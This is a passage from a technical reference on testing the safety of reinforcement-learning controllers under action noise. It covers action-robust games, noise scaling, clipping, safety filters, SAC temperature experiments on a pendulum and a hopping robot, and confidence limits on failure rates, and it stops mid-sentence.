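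Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two worst-case games. In both, an adversary that knows the controller's policy π has its own policy $\bar\pi$, and chooses it to make the expected return as low as possible. (The paper writes α for the mixing weight β.)

The *probabilistic action-robust* game uses replacement. With probability β, the system executes the adversary's action instead of the controller's:

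$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid x) = (1-\beta)\,\pi(a \mid x) + \beta\,\bar\pi(a \mid x).$$

The *noisy action-robust* game uses blending. Both players draw an action at every step, and the system executes the weighted average:

$$\tilde u = (1-\beta)u + \beta v, \qquad u \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\quad v \sim \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Tessler and colleagues relate replacement to abrupt events, such as someone pushing the robot, and blending to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight.

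The replacement game always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Let Q(x, a) be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The value of the game then satisfies

$$V(x) = (1-\beta)\max_a Q(x,a) + \beta \min_b Q(x,b).$$

Only one player's action takes effect on any step, so the adversary's best choice does not depend on the controller's. The controller only needs to take the action with the highest Q, and mixing in other actions cannot improve on it.

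In the blending game, the effect of one player's action depends on the other's. The paper's counterexample has a single state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. If the controller always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, and the reward is $(1-2\beta)^2$, or 0.64 at β = 0.1. No deterministic policy can do better at that β. If the controller instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict which, so its best choice is 0 and the expected reward is $(1-\beta)^2$, or 0.81. A worst-case blending test can therefore give a lower reward for the mode of a policy than for the random policy it came from.

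The replacement game is also a special case of a *robust decision process*, in which the designer specifies a set of possible dynamics and rewards and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. Here the set contains all dynamics of the form

$$\tilde P(x' \mid x,a) = (1-\beta)\,P(x' \mid x,a) + \beta\,P^{\bar\pi}(x' \mid x),$$

where $P^{\bar\pi}(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of reaching x′ when the adversary acts, and the rewards mix in the same way. This is convenient because one number, β, defines the whole set. But the set contains only changes that some permitted action could have caused. A gust stronger than the motor lies outside it.

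*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives another proof of the deterministic result for episodes of fixed length. It also points out that replacement changes the probability of any set of actions by at most β. Its performance guarantees, like those of Tessler and colleagues, concern the return.

For a safety constraint, worst-case replacement can be severe even at a small β. In a simulation of the pendulum equations, a controller can still recover a rod that starts upright and motionless after three full pushes in a row, but not after four. At β = 0.1, the adversary gets four turns in a row in about 1.8% of 200-step episodes, so even the best controller would exceed a 1% failure limit. In an endless run, four turns in a row are certain to occur eventually, so no controller could meet the strict requirement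 of never failing.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues trained policies in both games on simulated robots, using DDPG, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies. They first tuned the settings on a one-legged hopper, trying values of β from 0.01 to 0.2 and testing the policies on hoppers with masses not used in training. Values between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best in the replacement game, but there was no clear pattern in the blending game. They then used β = 0.1 on other robots and tested the policies by replacing their actions with random ones at various probabilities. In most tasks, policies from both games earned more reward than ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance.

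These results measure returns and don't count entries into a failure set. The main exception to the good results is InvertedPendulum, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, and the task most like the pendulum in this reference. Training in the replacement game did worse there than ordinary training. The controller earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so a lower return means the pole fell earlier. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on the hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the controller to learn to balance at all.

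Random and worst-case tests can rank controllers differently. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same policies under several disturbances, none of which changed any part of the action by more than ε. The table gives average returns on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, for the standard algorithm TD3 and for TD3 trained with random action noise.

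| Disturbance in the test | TD3 | TD3 with noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5548 | 5330 |
| Uniform on (−ε, ε) | 5447 | 4766 |
| Either −ε or ε, at random | 4656 | 4360 |
| Worst error for one step | 3435 | 3283 |
| Worst error, assuming more to come | 719 | 2130 |

Ordinary TD3 lost only 2% of its return under uniform noise and looked like the more robust controller, but under the strongest disturbance it lost 87% and earned about a third as much as the alternative. The standard errors, at several hundred points, are too small to explain that reversal. The third row also shows that disturbances with the same ε can differ in strength, since errors of size exactly ε have a standard deviation 1.73 times that of uniform noise.

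Nie and colleagues also retested the two methods of Tessler and colleagues and reported the better score for each test. On Ant, that score was only 705 with no disturbance. On Hopper, it was 2381 under the worst one-step errors, compared with 1110 for ordinary TD3. The benefit of training in these games therefore varies a lot between tasks. This matters more for choosing a training method than for choosing a test.

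All these adversaries try to lower the return. The attacks on observations described earlier showed that such an adversary can miss the disturbances that break a constraint, so a worst-case safety test should reward the adversary for driving the system into the failure set. Success gives the tester a definite counterexample, but a failed search may have missed one, because a learned adversary only approximates the worst case.

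Random noise is the more natural way to test a limit on violations such as "at most 1% of runs", provided its distribution fairly describes the expected disturbances. Searching for bad cases is also useful, but the failure rate in that search is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Scaling the noise to the actuator

An ε of 0.5 is 25% of the maximum torque for the pendulum with a limit of 2, but only 3% for the vertex-network pendulum with a limit of 15. Reporting the ratio $\varepsilon/u_{\max}$ alongside ε is clearer.

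Percentages also need a stated reference value. Guo and colleagues describe a noise level of 0.05 as 2.5% of the maximum allowed value. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) describes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 as 5% of the action range. The two percentages are consistent if commands run from −1 to 1, the first is a percentage of the full width, 2, and the second is a percentage of the largest command, 1. For the pendulum, "50% of the action range" could likewise mean 1 or 2, depending on which reference value is used.

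Measuring the actuator's actual errors is one way to set the lower end of the test range. The upper end should reflect how much noise the best possible controller could withstand. If the noise always pushes the rod outwards with strength ε, the motor has at most 2 − ε left to oppose gravity. At ε = 1, it can hold the rod still only up to 11.5 degrees, compared with 23.6 degrees without noise. At ε = 2, the noise can cancel the motor completely, so no policy can guarantee that the rod stays up. Random noise rarely pushes the same way for long, so a test at ε = 2 can still compare controllers, but a failure there doesn't show that a better policy was available.

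The relevant scale may also be the size of the controller's corrections, which can be much smaller than the actuator's limit. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studies a simulated two-legged runner with a separate recovery policy that takes over near danger. With Gaussian noise on every action, including the recovery actions, the average number of falls was 164 at σ = 0, 182 at 0.05 and 388 at 0.10. At 0.20 the noise was about as large as the recovery actions themselves, and the average was 1,659. Falls varied widely between training runs. The researchers also retrained the controller at each noise level, so the experiment doesn't test noise stronger than in training, but it does suggest comparing the noise with the actions meant to prevent failure.

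The noise strength that matters also differs between kinds of controller. π₀, one of the robot controllers that Guo and colleagues tested, completed 52.4% of tasks at a noise level of 0.05 and none at 0.1, which they consider ordinary or even low in reinforcement learning. By contrast, *EpiFlow* (2026) tested policies learned from recorded data with Gaussian noise at 5%, 10% and 20% of the largest action. Safety costs rose only mildly under small and moderate noise, while the reward fell more noticeably as the noise grew. Testing at several noise strengths is therefore more useful than testing at one.

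### Clipping the noisy action

If the controller commands −2 and the noise adds −0.5, the sum is a torque that the motor can't produce. The tester can *clip* the sum to the permitted range:

$$\tilde u_t = \min\big(u_{\max},\, \max(-u_{\max},\, u_t + w_t)\big).$$

Clipping the noisy action to the motor's physical limit is right when the noise represents an error in the command, because the motor still can't exceed that limit. An outside force such as wind adds to whatever the motor does, so noise that represents one should not be clipped this way.

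Clipping matters most when the controller is already using full torque to prevent a fall. If it commands −2 under uniform noise with ε = 1, the average torque without clipping is still −2. Clipping removes the errors that would have strengthened the torque, so the average becomes −1.75, which can balance gravity only up to 20.5 degrees. But clipping also reduces the standard deviation of the torque from 0.58 to 0.32, so whether it makes the test harder overall depends on the state and on how long the controller stays at its limit.

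Some simulators clip actions automatically. Pendulum-v1 limits the torque inside its update step, so if a tester adds noise to the action beforehand, the simulator clips the action and noise together. To imitate wind, the tester has to add a force inside the dynamics.

### Before or after a safety filter

Some controllers include a safety filter F, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it looks unsafe. The noise can enter before the filter or after it:

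$$\tilde u_t = F(x_t,\, u_t + w_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde u_t = F(x_t, u_t) + w_t.$$

Noise added before the filter simulates a bad policy, and noise added after it simulates a faulty actuator. For example, when the rod is at rest at 23 degrees, only torques between about −1.73 and −2 are viable. Suppose the policy commands −2, the noise adds 0.5, and an ideal filter replaces any unviable torque with the nearest viable one. If the noise is added before the filter, the filter receives −1.5, changes it to −1.73, and keeps the rod inside the kernel. If the noise is added after the filter, the filter passes −2 unchanged, the motor delivers −1.5, and the rod can no longer avoid falling.

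*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses action noise in the first way. The noise has a standard deviation of half the action range, and the test varies how often the noise occurs to see how well a learned safety critic handles poor actions from the policy. Haroon and colleagues applied their disturbances directly to the physical system, after the override had chosen an action. Only their method tests whether the constraint holds when the machine doesn't carry out the final command exactly. A controller could pass the first kind of test with very large noise and still fail the second with small noise, so the ε values from the two tests aren't comparable.

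### How much the actions already varied in training

Before calling the test noise "stronger than in training", the tester needs to know what happened in training. Lee and colleagues, for example, added noise with the same standard deviation, 0.05, in both training and evaluation. The comparison is harder for Massiani and colleagues' test. They added external noise only in the test, but their random policies already varied the actions during training, so the executed actions did not necessarily vary more in the test.

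Whether this variation prepares a controller for noise depends partly on the algorithm. Massiani and colleagues cite a textbook example in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and occasionally moves at random during training. SARSA, which accounts for those random moves when it evaluates its policy, learned to keep away from the edge. Q-learning, which evaluates actions as if every later action will be the best one, learned the shorter, riskier route. Like SARSA, SAC's critic evaluates future actions drawn from the random policy, so the policy's own spread can encourage caution much as external noise does.

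To measure the spread, the tester can run the random policy from the end of training without added noise and save the states it visits. At each saved state, the tester draws many actions, subtracts the mode from each, and calculates the standard deviation of the differences. This number can be compared with $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$, the standard deviation of the test noise. If the spread is 0.8, test noise with ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58 and varies the actions less than training did. The noise would vary them more only if ε exceeded 1.39. A policy that chose pendulum torques completely at random would have a spread of 1.15, the same as uniform noise with ε = 2.

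If only the entropy h of a bell-shaped policy over one action is available, the standard deviation can be calculated as $e^h/\sqrt{2\pi e}$, or about $e^h/4.13$. Entropy can be negative because the actions are continuous, and an entropy of −1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.09. Many programs rescale commands to run from −1 to 1, in which case the pendulum's standard deviation in units of torque is twice the calculated value. The conversion from entropy is only approximate if the program also squeezes the bell curve to fit the permitted range.

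Averaging the spread of a policy's actions over all states can mislead, because the policy may act randomly where randomness is harmless and almost deterministically near danger, as in Eysenbach and Levine's demonstration with penalized regions. Suppose the spread is 1.0 when the rod is upright and 0.1 when it is close to the balance limit. Uniform noise with ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29 everywhere, so it is weaker than the training variation when the rod is upright but nearly three times as strong near the limit, where it can do the most harm. The comparison should therefore focus on states with few viable actions.

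This also affects comparisons between temperatures, because a higher temperature usually gives a wider spread of actions in training. The same ε therefore goes less far beyond the training conditions for a high-temperature controller than for a low-temperature one. If the high-temperature controller fails less often, part of the reason may be that it trained more on recovering from bad actions. Reporting each controller's spread, and how often its random policy fails without external noise, would let readers judge how much of the difference this could explain.

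## Running the test and reading the result: a pendulum and a hopping robot

Once the failure limit and the noise are set, the tester can run the controller and count failures. Massiani and colleagues did this for the leaning pendulum and for a simulated one-legged robot. Their averages show a clear effect of the training temperature but leave out some things an engineer would want to know before trusting a controller.

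### The protocol

1. Write down what counts as a pass: the failure set, the starting states, the episode length, the form of the noise, the highest acceptable failure rate at a stated ε, and the lowest acceptable task performance.
2. Freeze the policy, and save its weights together with the versions of the simulator and libraries. If training left several saved copies, choose one by a rule that doesn't use the noise test.
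3. Choose between the mode and randomly drawn actions, and test whichever the real machine will use.
4. Run a batch of episodes without noise, then repeat at larger and larger ε until most episodes fail.
5. Count the episodes that never enter the failure set, and note the step at which each of the others failed.
6. Record the return beside the success rate, along with a direct measure of the task, such as distance travelled.
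7. Train the controller again from scratch with other random seeds, and repeat steps 2 to 6 for each policy.

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In this section, it stands for a whole training run, because changing the seed changes the network's initial weights and the experience it trains on, and often produces a noticeably different policy.

For step 2, Massiani and colleagues kept the copy with the highest training objective (the return plus the weighted entropy). Choosing the copy with the fewest failures in the noise test would have made the result look too good, since some copies do well by luck.

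In step 3, sampling actions from the policy adds its own randomness to the test noise. A high-temperature policy may then fail at ε = 0 because it drew a bad action, even if its mode is safe. With SAC, the deterministic action may not be the mode. SAC draws a number from a normal distribution and squeezes it into the permitted range, and many programs use the squeezed mean as the deterministic action. If the distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation above 0.71 before squeezing, the most probable actions lie towards the two ends of the range rather than at its centre. A report of the test should therefore state how the program computed the action.

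Step 4 starts at zero noise to distinguish a controller that can't tolerate noise from one that was never safe. It continues past the breaking point because weak noise may not reveal differences between controllers. The pendulum's average success rate was 1.00 at all ten training temperatures when ε = 0.2, but ranged from 0.16 to 1.00 when ε = 1.0.

### The pendulum

Massiani and colleagues trained SAC without external noise for 250,000 steps per run, using ten fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and 25 seeds at each. They then ran the mode of each of the 250 policies for 100 episodes at each of eleven noise strengths between 0 and 2.0, for a total of 275,000 test episodes. As before, the rod reaching 90 degrees counted as failure, the reward encouraged moving it towards 40 degrees, and the motor's torque could not exceed 2 in magnitude.

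The table gives the average success rate over the 25 seeds for some of the settings, with the standard deviation between seeds in parentheses.

| Temperature α | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 1.6 | ε = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 (0.36) | 0.16 (0.21) | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| 0.2 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.96 (0.10) | 0.46 (0.20) | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.01) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.92 (0.04) | 0.42 (0.05) |
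| 0.9 | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.66 (0.04) |
| 1.0 | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.96 (0.11) | 0.92 (0.20) | 0.61 (0.21) |

If a pass requires an average success rate of at least 0.95, the strongest tested noise that allows a pass is 0.4 at a temperature of α = 0.1, 1.0 at α = 0.2, 1.4 at α = 0.5 and 1.6 at α = 0.9. Much of the gain comes from raising α from 0.1 to 0.2. At all eleven noise strengths, the average success rate never falls as α rises from 0.1 to 0.9. At α = 1.0, it drops slightly under strong noise, and results vary more between seeds.

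The controllers trained at higher temperatures hold the rod closer to upright because fewer viable actions are left when it leans. Leaning makes failure more likely because the motor has less torque left to correct an outward error. Holding the rod still at 20 degrees takes a torque of 1.71, which leaves 0.29 for correction. At 10 degrees it takes 0.87 and leaves 1.13.

The return is lower when the rod stays closer to upright, because the reward is highest at 40 degrees. Holding the rod at 20 degrees for all 200 steps gives a return of about −24 (the simulator uses radians). Holding it at 10 degrees gives about −55, and holding it upright gives about −97. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern in their undisturbed test episodes, where the return fell as the training temperature rose.

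Every episode starts with the rod upright and still, whereas the standard Pendulum-v1 starts at a random angle and speed, according to Farama's *Pendulum* page. The results therefore give the chance of failure only from the safest state in the viability kernel, but the same paper's strict definition of safety covers every state in the kernel. A controller could pass this test and still handle a rod that starts at 20 degrees badly. The sweep ended at ε = 2.0, where the policies trained at α = 0.9 still succeeded in 66% of episodes, so it did not reach the point where most of their episodes fail.

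### The hopping robot

The second system, Hopper-v4, is a flat figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The controller sets the torques at three joints, each between −1 and 1. According to the simulator's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the robot counts as "healthy" while its torso is at least 0.7 metres up and leans by no more than 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. There are also very loose limits on the other positions and speeds. Massiani and colleagues used the unhealthy states as the failure set, so the robot can fail well before it hits the ground.

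An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds. At each step the robot earns 1 point for being healthy, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. Massiani and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps and tested noise strengths from 0 to 1.0, again with ten temperatures, 25 seeds and 100 episodes per setting.

| Temperature α | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1.0 |
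|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 (0.20) | 0.76 (0.26) | 0.31 (0.35) | 0.05 (0.12) | 0.00 (0.01) |
| 0.4 | 0.96 (0.20) | 0.99 (0.05) | 0.67 (0.33) | 0.27 (0.31) | 0.09 (0.22) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.95 (0.15) | 0.54 (0.38) | 0.23 (0.40) | 0.14 (0.27) |
| 0.8 | 1.00 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.92 (0.19) | 0.58 (0.43) | 0.42 (0.42) |
| 1.0 | 0.89 (0.29) | 0.85 (0.33) | 0.83 (0.33) | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.48 (0.43) |

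Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the success rate at ε = 0.5 from 0.31 to 0.92, but the relationship is much less regular than on the pendulum. At α = 1.0, the policies succeeded in only 89% of episodes without any noise, and adding noise up to 0.5 barely lowered that. It looks as if roughly three of the 25 policies usually fail even without noise, while noise of this strength hardly affects the majority. An engineer who looked only at ε = 0.5 might blame the noise for the failures, most of which would have happened without it.

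With a pass mark of 0.95, the temperatures 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 fail at ε = 0. Of the others, 0.9 does best, passing up to ε = 0.5.

The two robots can't be compared directly at the same temperature, because the temperature weighs entropy against reward and their rewards are on different scales. Noise at half the actuator's range also isn't equally severe on both. If the noise changes at every step, the hopper gets a new error every 0.008 seconds and the pendulum every 0.05 seconds, so the errors have more chance to cancel on the hopper. But the hopper has three noisy joints and must stay within a much smaller angle.

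Massiani and colleagues also report that the hopper's gait became slower at higher temperatures. At the highest temperatures, some trained policies still moved slowly forward, while others stood still and collected the healthy reward.

The main text and the description of the environment give the hopper's failure penalty as 500, but the table of training settings gives 300. The README of the published code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the temperatures and seeds but not the penalty. Anyone repeating the experiment can check the value in the hopper's training script, and could run both values to see whether the difference matters. It could, because a higher temperature can make a fixed penalty too weak to deter failure.

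### What a run without failures can rule out

Suppose one policy gets through 100 noisy episodes without failing. If its true failure probability is q, the chance of this is $(1-q)^{100}$, which is practically zero for q = 10% and 4.8% for q = 3%. The usual convention is to reject any q that gives the observed result a chance below 5%, so a failure rate of up to about 3% remains possible.

For n episodes without failure and a confidence level C, the limit is

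$$q_{\max} = 1-(1-C)^{1/n}.$$

At C = 95% this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a paper on small medical trials, recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, for example, 100 episodes without failure only rule out failure rates above 4.5%.

Published intervals can differ because some put the whole 5% error into an upper limit on the failure rate, while others split it between an upper and a lower limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses a two-sided interval and gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials. The one-sided limit is 86.1%. For 100 successes in 100 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.6% with a two-sided interval and 3.0% with a one-sided one. This small difference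 can decide whether a controller passes, so the tester should choose the method beforehand.

The textbook formula for a standard error does not work here because it estimates uncertainty from the observed variation. With 100 successes there is no variation, so the resulting interval has zero width. *Physical AI* recommends the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval for rates near 0 or 1. The formula above is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for no failures. If there are some failures, the limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer is exactly 5%.

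These limits assume that each episode is a separate random trial. *CORE-RL* meets this condition by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode. The pendulum test doesn't meet it at ε = 0, because its starting state is fixed, its dynamics contain no randomness and the mode always takes the same action in the same state. All 100 episodes of a policy are therefore identical, and running one would be enough. On a physical robot, a warm motor or a worn joint can also make episodes resemble each other, and *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment and operators can make trials dependent.

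#### Rounded averages

A success rate of 1.00 in these results can include some failures, because an average over 2,500 episodes rounds to 1.00 with as many as 12 failures. At α = 0.3 and ε = 1.0, the average is 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so at least one episode must have failed. For example, one policy failing in ten of its 100 episodes, with no failures from the other 24 policies, would give these figures.

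Reporting the number of failures and episodes avoids this problem. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) asks researchers to do so for a related reason. It gives the example of two robot policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and 11 of 17 attempts (65%). If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is roughly a one in nine chance that the policy with the lower score is actually better.

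#### How many episodes a 1% limit needs

A hundred episodes are too few to show that at most 1% of runs fail. The tester needs 299 if none fail and 473 if one does.

The smallest test that could show this is often a poor choice, because good controllers are likely to fail it. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a failure. A test of 2,000 episodes allows up to 12 failures, and the same controller passes it 79% of the time. Simulated pendulum episodes take so little compute that there is little reason not to run thousands.

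A tester also must not restart the test after each failure until a clean run appears, because with enough attempts a controller with a 2% failure rate would pass, just as the one with a 0.5% rate would. When each trial takes a lot of time or money, a sequential test lets the tester check the results along the way and stop early, because its thresholds account for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing two robot policies that needs 10 to 50 trials and saves up to 32% of them.

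#### Comparing two controllers

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends about 100 trials for reporting a single success rate. With that many trials, the uncertainty is at most about ten percentage points in each direction, and it is largest when the rate is near 50%. This is precise enough to tell 0.16 from 1.00, but not 0.92 from 0.97.

Testing both controllers on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this with teams of robots and counts only the cases where one policy succeeds and the other fails. In a noise test, the tester can save 100 sequences of random errors and apply each one to both controllers.

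For example, suppose that controller A fails on 12 sequences and controller B on 5. If the sequences were different for each controller, the gap would be 1.8 standard errors, which is rather weak evidence. Now suppose that the sequences were the same and that A failed on all five where B failed. The controllers then differ on seven sequences, and B did better on every one. If neither controller were better, the chance of B doing better on all seven would be 1 in 128. Pairing helps less if the two controllers are in very different positions when the same errors occur, as two hoppers might be if their gaits have drifted out of step.

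### Policies and training runs

Whether 25 seeds with 100 episodes each count as 25, 100 or 2,500 trials depends on what the tester wants to know.

If the engineer will deploy one particular policy, only that policy's 100 episodes count directly. If the engineer wants the average failure rate of the 25 existing policies, all 2,500 episodes count, and seeing no failures would put the upper limit on that rate near 0.12%. But a claim that the training method produces safe policies also covers policies nobody has trained yet, so the sample for that claim is the 25 training runs. Running 10,000 episodes with each policy would measure those 25 more precisely without adding any information about a 26th.

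If all 25 runs produce a good policy, up to about 11% of future runs could still produce a bad one, by the same formula with n = 25. The rule of three would give 12% because it is less accurate for small samples.

Other robotics papers count in the same way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* states that the sample size for a claim about objects the robot has never handled is the number of objects, not the number of attempts. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which a language model sets up the training of robot policies, counts each complete run of generation and training as one trial. Even ten successes in ten such trials give a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate.

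#### What the standard deviation can reveal

The pendulum policies trained at α = 0.1 had an average success rate of 0.73 at ε = 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If they all had a true success rate of 0.73, chance differences between batches of 100 episodes would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so their true success rates must differ a lot. For example, eighteen policies with a success rate of 0.95 and seven with 0.15 would give the reported average and spread, even though none of them would be close to the average.

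By contrast, the policies trained at α = 0.5 averaged 0.67 at ε = 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the 25 policies may be practically equivalent, each failing in about a third of episodes. The two averages are close, but the sensible responses differ. At α = 0.1, the engineer can train several controllers and discard the bad ones. At α = 0.5, nothing suggests that another training run would help, so the engineer would need to change the training or reduce the noise.

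The standard deviations in the hopper results suggest that a single policy accounts for the failures. At α = 0.4 and no noise, the average was 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is what 24 policies that never fail and one that always fails would produce. The figures are 0.98 and 0.10 at ε = 0.1, and 0.99 and 0.05 at ε = 0.2. These are consistent with the 24 policies still never failing and the other one succeeding in about half, then about three-quarters, of its episodes. Presumably, this policy makes the same mistake every time when nothing disturbs it, and a little noise sometimes prevents that mistake. More noise is therefore not always a harder test, which is another reason to measure several strengths.

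Readers can also mistake the standard deviation between seeds for the uncertainty of the average. With 25 seeds, the standard error of the average is a fifth of the standard deviation. For the hopper at ε = 0.5, the difference between α = 0.1 and α = 0.8 is 0.61, or nearly eight standard errors, so luck with the seeds is not a plausible explanation. The difference between α = 0.4 and α = 0.5 (0.67 against 0.54) is opposite to the expected direction, but it is only 1.3 standard errors.

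The policies trained at α = 0.4 did better than those trained at α = 0.5 at seven consecutive noise strengths, from 0.2 to 0.8. These seven comparisons are not independent confirmations, because each row of the results uses the same 25 policies at every noise strength. A few unlucky training runs therefore lower the whole row.

A list of the 25 success rates would be more useful than their average and standard deviation. A report that omits the list could instead give the lowest rate and the number of policies that meet the limit.

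#### Choosing the best policy

If an engineer trains 25 policies and deploys the one that tests best, the success rate from that test is too high. Suppose all 25 had a true success rate of 95%. There is about a 61% chance that at least one would fail no more than once in 100 episodes. The engineer might conclude that this policy fails 1% of the time, when its true failure rate is 5%. Testing the chosen policy again with new noise corrects this.

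### Episode length

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends that anyone who reads "no adverse events" ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a noise test, because a controller that runs for longer has more chances to fail.

Suppose that a pendulum controller succeeds in 95% of 200-step episodes and that its chance of failing is the same at every step. Over 1,000 steps it has to survive five such periods, so its success rate is $0.95^5$, or 77%. The chance of failing at each step, called the *hazard*, is only about 0.026%. In general, if S is the success rate over T steps, the rate over T′ steps is

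$$S' = S^{\,T'/T}.$$

A pendulum episode lasts 10 seconds (200 steps) and a hopper episode lasts 8 seconds (1,000 steps), so success rates per episode are fairly comparable in real time despite the different step counts. Both episodes are very short compared with the running time of a machine that has to operate all day.

The hazard may not be constant. The rod starts upright and then moves towards its preferred angle, so the first few steps are probably safer than the rest. Recording when each failure happens would help check this. With a constant hazard and a success rate of 95%, about 25 of 1,000 rods would fall in the first 100 steps and 25 in the next 100. If instead 5 fell in the first 100 steps and 45 in the next 100, and the later hazard continued, only 66% would survive 1,000 steps.

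The formula also applies only to a single policy, not to an average over seeds. Suppose that 19 policies out of 20 never fail and one always fails immediately. The average success rate is 95% at both 200 and 1,000 steps. If all 20 had the same constant hazard instead, the rate would fall from 95% to 77%. So we can't use the hopper's 0.92 at α = 0.8 and ε = 0.5 to predict how the policies would do over a minute. If they all had the same constant hazard, the success rate would drop to about 54%, but the standard deviation of 0.19 shows that they differ.

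With bounded noise, some policies may have a hazard of exactly zero, because even the largest possible errors never push the system out of a region from which the policy can recover. But a test can't distinguish such a policy from one with a very small hazard. If the mission is much longer than an episode, it is safest to run at least some episodes for the full length of the mission.

### Passing by doing nothing

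A hopper that stands still has few ways to fall, and Massiani and colleagues call standing still arguably the most robust behaviour. An engineer who looked only at success rates could pick a policy that stands still and wrongly conclude that training had produced a safer way to hop.

The paper does not state how many policies stood still at each temperature, so the average success rates don't show how much of the improvement at high temperatures comes from standing. At ε = 0.5, the average rose from 0.31 at α = 0.1 to 0.92 at α = 0.8. If the policies standing still never fell and the ones still hopping were no better than those at α = 0.1, 22 of the 25 policies at α = 0.8 would have to be standing still to explain the whole rise. That seems unlikely, given that Massiani and colleagues describe standing as one of two outcomes, so the hopping itself probably became more robust.

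The result at ε = 1.0 is less clear. The average success rate at α = 0.8 was 0.42. If ten of the 25 policies stood still and never fell, they would account for 0.40 of that, and the other fifteen would fail almost every time. To check whether this happened, a tester would need each policy's distance travelled and success rate.

The return helps identify these policies, but it can also mislead. A robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps is safe but useless, and it earns about 1,000. A robot that hops at 1.5 metres per second and falls after 400 steps earns the same, before any failure penalty. Distinguishing them requires both the return and the success rate. Forward speed while the robot is healthy is a better measure still, because an early fall does not lower it.

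For the newer Hopper-v5, the Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800. Staying healthy provides 1,000 of that, so the robot would need to average about 2.8 metres per second, or travel some 22 metres in an episode, to earn the rest. A safety test does not need a threshold this high. A minimum average speed of 1 metre per second, equivalent to a return of about 2,000, would already exclude every policy that stands still.

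The tester can combine the two requirements by counting an episode as a success only if the robot stays out of the failure set and covers the minimum distance. All the confidence limits above then apply to the combined count. Reporting falls and slow runs separately is still useful, because they need different remedies.

A safe controller must be able to reach the minimum. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* finds that rewarding entropy can cause failure in tasks that need precise actions, so a low return may come from the training method rather than the task. In other cases, the noise makes the task impossible to do safely. On the pendulum, for example, a steady outward error of 1.0 reduces the largest lean the motor can hold to 11.5 degrees, so no controller could meet a minimum lean of 15 degrees and still guarantee safety against that error.

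## Making failure costly enough in training

If a controller fails its noise test, especially if it already fails at ε = 0, the first thing to check is whether training penalised failure heavily enough. Algorithms such as SAC maximise a single number and have no separate rule against entering the failure set. Restricting the controller to viable actions would solve this, but requires knowing the viability kernel. Engineers therefore usually subtract a failure penalty p from the reward when the system enters the failure set.

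### A finite penalty is enough without entropy

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues work out when penalizing failure produces a safe policy. In their simplest example, a robot at the edge of a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, five seconds away. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 point per second while falling and receives a penalty of p points when it lands. Discounting shrinks later rewards by a factor of e each second. Driving to the far end is then worth −0.99, and a one-second fall is worth 0.63 − 0.37p, so the robot stays on the shelf only if p is above 4.4. If the fall takes three seconds, p has to be above 39.

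The general proof compares the same two options. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so the best safe return from a viable state doesn't depend on p. Outside the kernel, the system fails within some number of steps T whatever the controller does, so the penalty lowers the return by at least $p\gamma^T$. Raising p therefore makes leaving the kernel as unattractive as the designer likes. It is always the worse choice once p exceeds

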